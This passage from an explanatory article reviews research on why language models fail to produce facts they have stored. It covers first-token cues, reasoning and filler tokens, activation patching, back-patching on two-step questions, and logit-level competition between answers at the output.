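Reasoning doesn't have that limitation, because a model that writes out its reasoning before answering isn't given any part of the answer. The researchers sampled 16 such replies to each question and counted the question as solved if at least one was correct (pass@16). For Llama 3.1 8B, this solved 77 percent of the errors that the cue corrects and 59 percent of all errors. The second group includes the first, so these figures understate the contrast. The researchers' counts imply that sampled reasoning solved only 44 percent of the errors that the cue left uncorrected. For Llama 3.1 70B, it solved 62 percent of the errors that the cue corrects and 47 percent of all errors.

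The overlap shows that the model can reach many of these answers without a cue, which makes it less likely that the cue merely helps the model guess. Guessing is still possible, because a question with few plausible answers is easier to guess both with a cue and in 16 tries. Sok and colleagues describe pass@16 as the criterion Calderon and colleagues use to identify encoded facts, but Calderon and colleagues tested encoding with thinking switched off because a model may infer an answer while thinking.

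### How reasoning could help with a single fact

Reasoning helps with algebra because each line supplies something the next line needs. It is less obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a name or a year. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so differences in stored facts could not explain any difference in their answers. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the source of the Volvo bus question.

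At least 90 percent of SimpleQA-Verified questions concern a single fact. Reasoning did not clearly help more on the questions that the dataset's makers labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on the others. The comparison is imprecise because there were few such questions, but it does not support the idea that the gains come mainly from breaking complex questions into parts.

Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the model. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) report that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model trained to reason, scored 60.1 percent on TriviaQA with its usual reasoning and 45.2 percent without it. A much smaller reasoning model gained less than a point. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to think step by step, and the benefit was inconsistent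 across models and datasets.

### Extra tokens without content

Gekhman and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the first of which they call a computational buffer. Each token adds a position at which the network computes new vectors, and attention lets later positions use those vectors. The text at these positions might not matter, as long as the model can use them for computation it doesn't write out.

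They tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised the share of correct single replies from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

To check whether the model simply works better in its reasoning mode, whatever the text contains, they also ran it in that mode with "Let me think." written only once. The long filler did better than the short one, so its length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only until the input reached about 2,000 tokens, and it declined from about 4,000 onward. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several tasks, in which filler raised accuracy up to a point and very long filler reduced the gain.

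Longer filler adds computation, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that it also moves later tokens to new positions and changes what the model attends to. The paper also found that some filler tokens help more than others, and that the best ones differ between models. The name "computational buffer" therefore goes slightly beyond what the experiment establishes. Filler written in advance lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more layers of computation in sequence, because the model's output at one position never becomes the input at the next.

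In one published example, the question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its text only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't perform. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the short one. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence, because a model that gives neighbouring years similar probabilities will sometimes switch between them by chance.

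### Recalling related facts first

The second proposed mechanism is factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier for the model to recall. As in the Olympic example, the reasoning may itself contain the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used other model calls to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and delete those that only repeated the question. They then deleted any statement that linked either the gold answer or the model's own answer to the question. With reasoning switched off, they gave the model the remaining facts along with the question.

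The list raised pass@k well above what the model achieved with meaningless text of similar length, so extra tokens alone can't explain the gain. Putting the list in place of the model's reasoning raised pass@k even further, and on EntityQuestions the result matched full reasoning.

This filter still allowed facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and such a mention could make the model more likely to write the answer. With a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, the gain was smaller but still considerable. The stricter test is the better evidence for priming.

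A list can narrow the choice even if it doesn't contain the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first named Jitari Malla. When given facts about the earlier kings from its own reasoning, it correctly named Birendra. When given the meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. The list of the first nine kings doesn't include the tenth, so the model had to supply the name, but with the list it only had to continue a familiar sequence. As with completing a passage, success shows that the model has stored the sequence, but perhaps not that it can recall the tenth king in any other way.

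Full reasoning reached about 28 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 57 percent on EntityQuestions, on slightly reduced sets of questions, so filler alone produced well over half of the improvement. Gekhman and colleagues' conclusion that related facts account for most of the benefit of reasoning is therefore doubtful for a single reply, though it may hold when the model has many attempts.

A model may reach the answer first and then write facts that support it. Ma and Hewitt raised GPT-OSS-20B's TriviaQA score from 60.1 to 70.0 percent by rewarding correct trivia answers during training. When they read the new reasoning, they could not say that it had consistently improved. For many questions that the model answered correctly only after training, the correct answer just appeared earlier.

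Restoring an answer doesn't require reasoning. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers given directly, then tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Accuracy rose by a relative 27 percent or so. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but the original models could usually reach the same facts with 256 samples. Training had mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already give, and reasoning may sometimes do the same for a single reply.

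### When a recalled fact is false

A model that relies on its own facts can also reach a wrong answer. If it inserts a king who never reigned into the list, the ninth king moves into tenth place and the model may give his name as the answer.

To measure the risk from false facts, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each recalled fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of replies were correct when all the checked facts were true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

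Hard questions could explain part of this gap, since they may produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. To account for this, the researchers compared replies to the same question, using only questions with at least ten replies that contained false facts and ten that did not. Replies with false facts were still correct less often. But the researchers did not insert false facts into otherwise sound reasoning, so we can't tell how often a false fact caused the wrong answer. A model might have already selected the wrong king and then generated a list to match.

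The same checks can improve accuracy. In a simulation, keeping only replies whose recalled facts were all true raised the share of correct answers from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. But the web search supplies information that the model may lack, so a correct answer chosen this way is weaker evidence of what the model could recall.

### Trying both on one failure

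A tester using a cue on a single question can look for another question whose answer starts the same way. For example, St. Louis hosted the Olympics in 1904 and Stockholm in 1912. If the model names the wrong city for both years without help, the tester can give it "S" as the start of each answer. The cue is identical, so any difference between the two answers has to come from the questions. A model that picks between the two cities at random has a one in four chance of getting both right, and about a one in a thousand chance of getting five such pairs right.

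Restricting the first token to those beginning with "S" is safer than typing the letter into the reply. The model's usual first token for the name is often longer than one letter, so typing the letter alone can lead it to a different answer. When Sok and colleagues typed the first letter, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 13 points, and in one case "G" changed the answer from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. When they restricted the choice of token instead, accuracy across the three benchmarks rose by 10.5 points. Restricting tokens requires control over decoding, which many commercial services don't offer.

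Reasoning is easier to test, because most products let the tester switch it on. The tester should compare several fresh replies with and without reasoning, and with filler too if the product allows. Marking where the right answer first appears in the reasoning also helps. If the answer comes before any related facts, those facts can't have prompted it. If it comes only at the end of a list or a deduction, the tester should check each step and then run the passage-completion test.

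## Checking whether recall failed inside the network

Giving a model the first token of an answer, or letting it reason first, may restore the answer without showing where the original run lost it. To find where, researchers trace the fact through the model's layers. If recall happens in a sequence of steps, it can fail at more than one of them, and activation patching can test each step separately.

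### From "France" to "Paris"

Most later work starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and for each used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly. Their account of how a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of France is" has three steps.

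1. Early layers enrich the state at "France" with many facts about the country, including its capital.
2. Attention brings the relation, "capital of", to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract "Paris" from the state at "France" and adds it to the state at the last position.

The evidence for enrichment comes from the logit lens. At the last token of "Iron Man", for example, GPT-2's highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the subject's last token also occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the feed-forward parts of early layers at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

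To find the order of the other two steps, they stopped the last position from attending to parts of the prompt, over a few layers at a time. Cutting it off from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, and cutting it off from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The other words mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

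In 68.2 percent of the sentences tested on GPT-2, at least one attention update at the last position favoured the model's answer over every other token. That token had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention selected it rather than just copying the top candidate. The test found no extraction by attention in the remaining sentences, so the account is incomplete even for GPT-2. It also describes only successful recall.

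### Where the sequence can break

If a model got the capital of France wrong, the trace inside the network should depend on which step failed. The table lists the traces that the three-step account predicts, assuming the tester has also found a reworded prompt that the model answers correctly.

| Step that fails | Likely error | Patch that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching "France" | The capital of another country | Copying the state at "France" from the reworded prompt restores "Paris" |
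| Bringing in the relation | A true fact of the wrong kind, such as "French" | Copying a middle-layer state at the last position from "The capital of Japan is" produces "Paris" |
| Extracting the answer | The capital of another country | Neither patch helps, but the failed run's enriched state at "France" still leads to "Paris" when copied into the reworded prompt |

The first patch needs a control, because the copied state might already contain the answer "Paris". The tester can copy the same state into the prompt "The official language of France is". If the model still answers "French", the patch supplied facts about France, whereas if it answers "Paris", the patch supplied the answer itself.

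The second patch is a cleaner test because its source prompt is about Japan, so the copied state can't contain "Paris". Agarwal (2026) tested this kind of patch in *Relation Before Entity* on four open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Copying a middle-layer state from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France should give "French" if the state contains only the relation, and "Japanese" if it also contains the country. At each model's best layer, these patches gave the first kind of answer in 79 to 86 percent of cases and the second kind in at most 11 percent.

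The relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject, such as a country, did. When Agarwal raised the required success rate for patches from 40 to 50 percent, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still came first in every model.

Agarwal also replaced the state at "France" with the state at "Japan". In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to "Tokyo", or to the corresponding answer in other prompts, 90 to 100 percent of the time, while patching the last position worked about 2 percent of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed. Agarwal concludes that information about the subject is available early and reaches the last position late. This conclusion is right about which country the prompt names. But in the first layers the patch does little more than swap one word for another, so it can't show that the model had already found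 Tokyo.

In a successful run, the late-layer state at the last position already contains the finished answer. Copying it into a failed run will therefore fix almost any failure, so the fix doesn't show testers which step went wrong.

### What later work changed

A better way to find out when enrichment is complete is to freeze the subject's state at one layer, pass it to every higher layer, and see whether the model still answers correctly. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) did this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts that each model answered correctly. On average, they could freeze the state after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This agrees with the 2023 account that the subject's state is ready early.

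Some researchers disagree with the common view that particular feed-forward layers store a given fact. To find the layers a model needed to produce a fact, they fed the other layers states from a prompt about a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. Each fact needed several layers, which were often not consecutive. For about 80 percent of facts, they also found a second set of layers that could produce the fact, usually deeper in the network. They don't know whether the models use these alternatives in ordinary runs.

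This redundancy makes single patches less conclusive. A successful patch may send the fact along a route the model would not normally use, and a failed patch may not show that the fact is missing. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the finished state of the subject and replaced its earlier states with those of another subject, Llama gave the wrong answer on 45 percent of prompts and Qwen on 56 percent. Both models had learned all these facts, but later positions sometimes also depended on the subject's earlier states. A tester should therefore patch the subject over a range of layers before concluding that its state lacks the fact.

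The location of the knowledge also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. The state at the subject's position can't always determine the answer either. In "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is", the state at "Mozart's" is identical because the model has not yet read "mother" or "father". *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found that deeper layers at the later positions combine Mozart's features with the relation to choose between Maria and Leopold.

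Other studies describe recall as several contributions that add up, rather than a single chain. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the main refinements of the standard picture. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives an example from four open models recalling facts that depend on the date. If a question asks who led a country in a given year, the year can affect the answer through the model's internal state at the country's name, or information about the year can pass directly to the last position. The models used both routes for most questions.

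Recall can also fail even if no single step breaks. Each route may add some support for the right answer, but the total may be too small. The three steps are still a good guide to where to look first.

### When the first of two answers comes late

Some questions need two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected between 202 and 595 failures on such questions for each of six models. For each failure, the model had answered both halves correctly when asked them separately, so missing knowledge could not explain the error.

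They suspected that the network identifies Lennon too late to recall his wife. If early layers hold the fact about her, but the network identifies Lennon only in a later layer, the state has already passed the layers that could have retrieved that fact.

The study used Patchscopes to see when Lennon appears. This method copies a state into a separate prompt and has the model describe what it represents. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model got the whole question right, and at layer 11.9 when it got it wrong. Results from the other models support the idea less clearly. The delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two models the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly.

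Their main experiment, back-patching, gives a late state another chance to pass through early layers.

1. Run the question and save the state at one position in a later layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the same question again, but put the saved state into an earlier layer, say layer 5, at the same position.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

Patching the last token of the first half, "Imagine" in this example, corrected 32 to 66 percent of the errors, depending on the model. The highest rate was in Pythia 6.9B. Patching the last token of the prompt corrected 36 to 62 percent. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, patching either token corrected about 57 percent.

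Back-patching is evidence about timing because the prompt and weights stay the same and the saved state comes from the failed run itself. If the model then answers "Yoko Ono", the failed run had already computed something that its earlier layers could have turned into the right answer.

### What else could make back-patching work

The success rates count a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the saved state comes from a later layer than the one that receives it. If each pair had an independent 0.2 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 63 percent of questions. Real pairs are far from independent, so accidents would produce fewer corrections, but a success rate based on the best of many attempts still needs a baseline for accidental successes. The reported 100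 percent success on questions that the models already answered correctly doesn't provide one, because it also requires only one pair to work.

Accident is a poor explanation for the whole effect because the successes follow a pattern. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last position worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the timing account predicts. A stronger test would replace the saved state with a random one of the same size. If random states repaired as many errors, the contents of the saved state would not matter. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses this kind of control in a different experiment, which copies states from a reasoning run into a run that answers directly.

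Even if back-patching genuinely repairs an answer, the first step's answer might not have come late. Back-patching lets a state pass through some layers twice, and the extra computation could strengthen a weak signal that had arrived on time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer an explanation of this sort in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They studied questions with up to four steps and found that the final answer could become readable before the intermediate ones. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject at layer 5.6. A strict order of steps can't explain this result, although they found no such inversion on two-step questions, the kind used in *Hopping Too Late*.

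Back-patching might also work by weakening a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidate answers to 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer (Leopold in this example) ranked first for 52.3 percent of questions, and the intermediate answer (Maria) ranked first for 42.4 percent, which accounts for most of the failures. Layers near the top of the network had strengthened the intermediate answer more than the right one. Timing is part of the problem, since the model uses information about Maria late, but the immediate cause of the error is competition between the two answers. In a similar case from *CaKE* (2025), a model had to name the country of the creator of *Hamlet*. "England" appeared around layer 27, but the model answered "Denmark", where the play is set.

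Experiments that write facts into a model's weights support the timing account without using back-patching. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that a new fact worked best in an early layer when it was the first fact needed to answer the question, and in a late layer when it was the second. Writing copies of the fact into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Inserted facts may not behave exactly like facts learned in training, but the result suggests that the order of layers matters.

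Timing therefore probably causes some failures on two-step questions, but the 66 percent figure doesn't measure how often. A tester without access to the weights can try a simpler version of the repair by writing the intermediate answer into the prompt. For example, the prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" lets the model start the second search at the first layer. Written reasoning can have the same effect if it names Lennon before the answer.

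### From a description to a name

A question that defines a word also has a hidden first step, since the model has to work out which object the description fits before naming it. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) studied this step with a task that is probably the closest equivalent of Brown and McNeill's for language models. It tested three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, on 200 everyday objects. Each object had a new description and a paraphrase, and 177 also had a dictionary definition. The paper treats the tip-of-the-tongue state only as an analogy.

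One test checked whether the model's internal state after a description contains information about the object's name. It compared that state with the states produced by the right name and ten control names. An object scored 1 if the right name was the closest, 1/2 if it was second, and so on, so random ordering would average 0.27. At the best layer, the averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

A second test used patching, copying the states at every token of the description into a prompt that had the word "thing" repeated in place of the description. When done halfway through the network, this made the right name far more probable than copying the states from an unrelated description did. But copying all these states comes close to copying the description itself, so success is almost guaranteed. Descriptions of similar objects are a fairer comparison, and the right description still made the name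 roughly 2 to 50 times as probable as those did.

The study planned to count name information as present only if patching and at least one other measure agreed. All nine combinations of model and description type met this rule. These nine results are not independent, because they share the same objects and come from only three models.

Two other results were much weaker. Patchscopes scored between 0.29 and 0.35, close to the chance level of 0.27. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied only the state at the last position, halfway through the network, the new descriptions made the right name at most 16 percent more probable than unrelated descriptions did, and no more probable than descriptions of similar objects did. Copying that position's state three quarters of the way through had a large effect.

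The three-step account helps explain that change. In Agarwal's models, information about the particular subject did not dominate the last position until 60 to 90 percent of the way through the layers. A patch at the halfway point may therefore have a weak effect because the name has not yet reached that position, even if the network has information about it.

The second question was whether the model's internal state differs when naming fails. Cárdenas Piepereit took objects that a model could not name, although it could pick the right description out of four, and compared them with similar objects that it named correctly. For both groups, Cárdenas Piepereit measured how reliably the state for a description matched the state for a paraphrase of it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

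| Model | Matched pairs | Objects not named | Objects named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Inconclusive |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.78 | 0.93 | Worse when naming failed, but not robustly |
| Phi-3-mini | 34 | 0.87 | 0.83 | No worse when naming failed, within the planned margin |

For SmolLM2, the planned test found a significant difference, but the uncertainty range estimated later included zero. Part of the difference was present in the word vectors before any layer processed them. A stable match between two descriptions shows only that the model represents them consistently, which it could do without having the name.

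A more direct comparison measured the probability of the name itself. In all three models, the patch that copied a whole description raised this probability about 5 to 12 times as much for objects the model had named as for those it had failed to name. The similarity test found no significant difference. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that name information was reduced but not absent in the failures. Some reduction was inevitable, because the study sorted objects partly by how probable the model made their names. The result doesn't show whether the information was weak from the start or was lost before reaching the last position.

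Other researchers need to repeat the study, preferably on larger models. It has one author, and AI agents wrote the objects' descriptions and the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. The author fixed the main analyses in advance, but in an internal document rather than a public registry. The comparison of named and unnamed objects replaced an earlier plan after the group sizes were known but before the main measurements. Planned tests with first letters and syllables were not run, so the study has no evidence on whether models can retrieve part of a word they fail to produce, as Brown and McNeill's students could.

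## Checking whether the answer lost to a competitor at the output

Even if a model recalls an answer, greedy decoding starts writing it only if its first token gets a higher logit than every other token. The selection margin measures how close the token came:

selection margin = logit of the correct token − logit of its strongest competitor

If the margin is negative, the model starts its answer with a different token, whatever its earlier layers contained. On the bus question, Gemma's 63-to-1 preference for "BMW" over "Volvo" implies a margin of about −4.1, the natural logarithm of 1/63, if each name is a single token and the model is equally likely to stop after either. Nobody can calculate a margin for the seahorse emoji because it has no correct token.

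A negative margin doesn't show whether the right token was weak, the competitor was strong, or some part of the network lowered the right token's score.

### Finding the answer in the middle layers

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether they could detect the first token of the right answer inside a model that then writes a different one. They gave 500 factual questions from the PopQA dataset to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a failure whenever the expected first token was not the highest-scoring token containing a letter or digit. Each model failed on 358 to 426 of the questions.

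For each failure, they examined the state at the end of the prompt, in layers from 40 to 90 percent of the way through the network. They called the answer readable if its first token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, the alternatives would be other people's birthplaces. Unlike the probe in *Inside-Out*, this test uses a state that forms before the model has read any candidate answer.

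They scored the tokens with three methods, which they call readers. The first was the logit lens. The second, the tuned reader, translates a middle-layer state into the form that the last layer uses and then applies the readout. It was trained without right answers. The third was a probe trained on other questions to score the right token above the alternatives. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe with a random candidate marked as right.

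| Reader | Failures with a readable answer, range over eight models (%) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8 |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5 |
| Probe | 27.2–30.8 |
| Control probe | 10.0–14.9 |
| All three readers agree | 9.8–16.0 |

Random scores would rank the right token above eight others one time in nine, or 11 percent, which is about the control probe's rate. Luck therefore accounts for part of each reader's total, but it is a poor explanation for how often the readers agree. In Llama 3.1 8B, three independent readers with these success rates would agree on about 5 percent of failures, but the actual readers agreed on 13 percent.

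The readers could still share a bias toward common answers, such as London for birthplaces. The control probe can't detect this bias, because it is trained on random labels and so never learns which answers are common. The 10 to 16 percent on which all three readers agree is the more cautious estimate, but it may also include some cases caused by this bias.

When the logit lens can read the right answer, some of the support for that answer seems to reach the output. Ruscio and Thompson removed the right token's direction from the layer where the lens detected the token most strongly, and the final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits. Removing a random direction changed the margin by less than 0.1. They treat these figures as provisional because they matched records by question text, and some questions occur more than once.

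### Raising the answer's score

They edited the final state to see how much support the right token lacked. A token's logit is the norm (length) of its readout vector, which is fixed, multiplied by the projection, which is how far the final state extends in that vector's direction. Adding some of that direction to the state therefore raises the logit.

Suppose the right token has a projection of 10 and a norm of 1.5. Its logit is 10 × 1.5 = 15. The strongest competitor has a logit of 17, so the margin is −2. If the projection is typically 12 when the model answers correctly, the experimenter raises it to 12, and the right token's logit becomes 12 × 1.5 = 18.

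The competitor's logit changes too, because its vector points partly in the same direction. If it gains 0.3 for each unit added, it rises to 17 + 2 × 0.3 = 17.6, and the right token wins by 0.4. A competitor that started at 18 would rise to 18.6 and still win. In general, the competitor stays ahead if

*z* + (*T* − *π*) × *o* > *T* × *n*

where *z* is the competitor's original logit, *π* is the right token's original projection, *T* is the target projection, *o* is the overlap (0.3 here), and *n* is the right token's norm.

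For *T*, Ruscio and Thompson used the median projection among the model's own successes. The edit put the right token first in 83 to 92 percent of failures, while an equally large change in a random direction did so in at most 0.6 percent. Setting the competitor's projection to the median for competitors in successful runs worked in only 3 to 8 percent of failures, perhaps because other wrong tokens still outscored the right one. So in most failures, the right token was too weak to come first even after its main competitor was adjusted.

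The high success rate is not evidence that the models nearly had the answers. The edit uses the gold answer and gives its first token as much support as a winning token typically has, and the same edit would probably make many wrong tokens win too. A random direction is a weak control because it doesn't favour any particular candidate. A better control would raise the token for someone else's birthplace to the same level. The experiment shows that more support would have been enough to change the first token, but not why the support was low.

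The edit also worked less well in small models from the newer Qwen3 family. It fixed the first token in 47 percent of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85 percent at 14 billion. In the smallest model, the inequality above held for 51 percent of failures. The inequality predicted nearly every outcome, but this does not test a theory, because the inequality follows from the arithmetic of the edit.

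In an earlier version of the study, the code normalised (rescaled) the final state twice, which changed one of the conclusions. The logits calculated from these states gave the model's own top token only 16 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100 percent after the correction. In the earlier version, raising the answer's support almost never changed the choice in Qwen2.5 3B. In the current version it changes the choice in 90.7 percent of failures, though the prompts and the set of failures also changed. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their claim that weak answers limit some models and strong competitors limit others. Anyone who calculates a margin from internal states should first check that the same calculation reproduces the model's output.

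### Why readable answers were not easier to fix

Failures were not generally easier to fix when the answer was readable in the middle layers. The edit fixed the first token in 74 to 90 percent of these failures, depending on the model and reader, compared with 83 to 92 percent of all failures. Among failures with similar margins, the edit's success rate was 7 to 16 percentage points lower when the logit lens could read the answer than when it could not, although in three of the eight models the difference could be due to chance.

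The edit may explain part of this. Suppose a readable answer starts with a projection of 11 instead of 10, and again has a margin of −2. Its logit is 16.5 and the competitor's is 18.5. Raising the projection to 12 adds only one unit, which brings the answer to 18 and the competitor to 18.8, so the answer still loses. In the real pairs, readable answers did start closer to the target in all eight models, so they got a smaller boost. The comparison therefore doesn't show that readable failures are harder to repair by other methods, though it does show that a tester can't assume that a readable answer almost won.

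Some competitors start with a higher score because they are common words. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all questions and applied the readout to the average, which gives each token a baseline score that doesn't depend on the particular question. The competitor's baseline was higher than the answer's in 67 to 82 percent of failures, and common tokens tended to have higher baselines. Some bias toward the competitor is expected, because they chose it for scoring highest. Removing the direction associated with frequency fixed only 2 to 5 percent of failures, so word frequency is rarely the whole problem.

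To find out where the support was lost, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another, such as "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". They found 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model. Three quarters of the way through the network, they copied the state at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected the first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, whereas copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12 percent.

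So the failed run's remaining layers could usually produce the right token when given a better state. In those cases, the problem began before the last quarter of the network, which counts against the idea that the last layers discarded a well-supported answer. This evidence covers only facts that the model can produce in some format, and only a few dozen pairs per model.

### From the first token to the full answer

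When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, only 30 to 38 percent of the failures ended in a correct full answer. The edit acts after the last layer, so it changes only the first token the model writes. The model then continues as if someone had typed that token, as in First-Token Cueing, so the two methods should give similar results.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the cue corrected 46 percent of errors and the edit led to correct answers in 38 percent of failures, but these percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Sok and colleagues counted all wrong full answers to questions whose main answer was longer than one token. Ruscio and Thompson counted questions on which the expected first token did not rank first. Their 358 failures for this model include 16 questions that it had already answered correctly under another accepted name, and leave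 out 18 that it began correctly but got wrong.

The edit also left the wrong first token in place in 15 percent of failures, which can't happen when someone types the token. Among failures in which the edit produced the right first token, at most 45 percent ended in a correct answer, close to the cue's 46 percent. The figures may be close partly by chance, because the experiments also used different questions and grading. Still, both suggest that more than half of this model's wrong answers involve more than a wrong first token.

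### An answer with several wordings

A right answer can also lose because its probability is split among several wordings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and all the accepted openings together had 0.501. The start of "Moscow" had only 0.312, but greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it chose "Moscow".

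The researchers add up the first-token probabilities of all accepted wordings and call the total the probability on the correct concept. They count a wrong answer as a commitment failure if this total is at least 0.2. They tested each model on 3,000 short questions. The table shows the smallest and largest models of each family, all trained to follow instructions. The last column counts only the commitment failures in which the first token was wrong.

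| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures (% of wrong answers) | With a wrong first token (% of wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47 | 10.2 |

The 47 percent is easy to misread because in about four fifths of commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable token and went wrong later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. The probability of "Adam" covers every Adam the model might name, so it is weak evidence that the model favoured Smith. The correct answer clearly lost to a competitor at the first token only in the failures in the last column.

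Counts from Yeom and colleagues show that larger models lose a smaller share of the answers to which they give substantial probability. Among all questions with a probability of at least 0.2 on the correct concept, including those the model answered correctly, the share with a wrong first token fell from 12 percent in the smallest Qwen model to 6 percent in the largest, and from 10 to 8 percent in the Llama models. Yeom and colleagues instead conclude that larger models misfire more often on what they know. The number of commitment failures does rise with size, but so does the number of questions on which the right answer has substantial probability. Commitment failures also make up more of the larger models' errors, partly because other errors become rarer.

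The researchers attribute the trend to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. But commitment failures also rose with size in the Llama models without that training, from 18 percent of errors in the 1B model to 40 percent in the 70B model. Instruction tuning better explains how strongly a model favours the wrong token when it makes a first-token error. The average probability of that token rose with size from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models, but stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 in the untuned ones.

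The evidence that probability is spread over wordings is also weaker than the main text suggests. In Qwen3.5 9B, the most probable correct wording had an average probability of 0.26 when the first token was wrong and 0.78 when the answer was right. An appendix puts the totals over all correct wordings at about 0.26 and 0.79, so in the failures the right answer usually had less probability overall, with nearly all of it on one wording. The results for answers written as full sentences are hard to use because the main text gives an average probability of 0.77 on the correct concept in wrong answers, while an appendix describes it as close to zero.

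Splitting matters more in small models and in those without instruction tuning. In a test on the largest models, Yeom and colleagues grouped the wordings of each candidate before choosing between candidates. This fixed about 6 to 7 percent of the first-token errors in the untuned models, but only about 2 percent in the tuned ones. Grouping could not have fixed the error on the bus question, because "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" have a combined probability of only about 0.012.

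### Weak support or active suppression

Researchers sometimes describe a right answer that fades in the last layers as suppressed. The word is useful only if it means something more specific than losing to another token. In active suppression, a component of the network lowers the right token's score, and removing that component brings the score back up.

Someone reading a logit lens can easily confuse suppression of the right token with growth of a competitor. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 before the last layer and its competitor has 14.

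| What the last layer does | Right token | Competitor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the competitor | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| Suppresses the right token | 12 | 14 | −2 |

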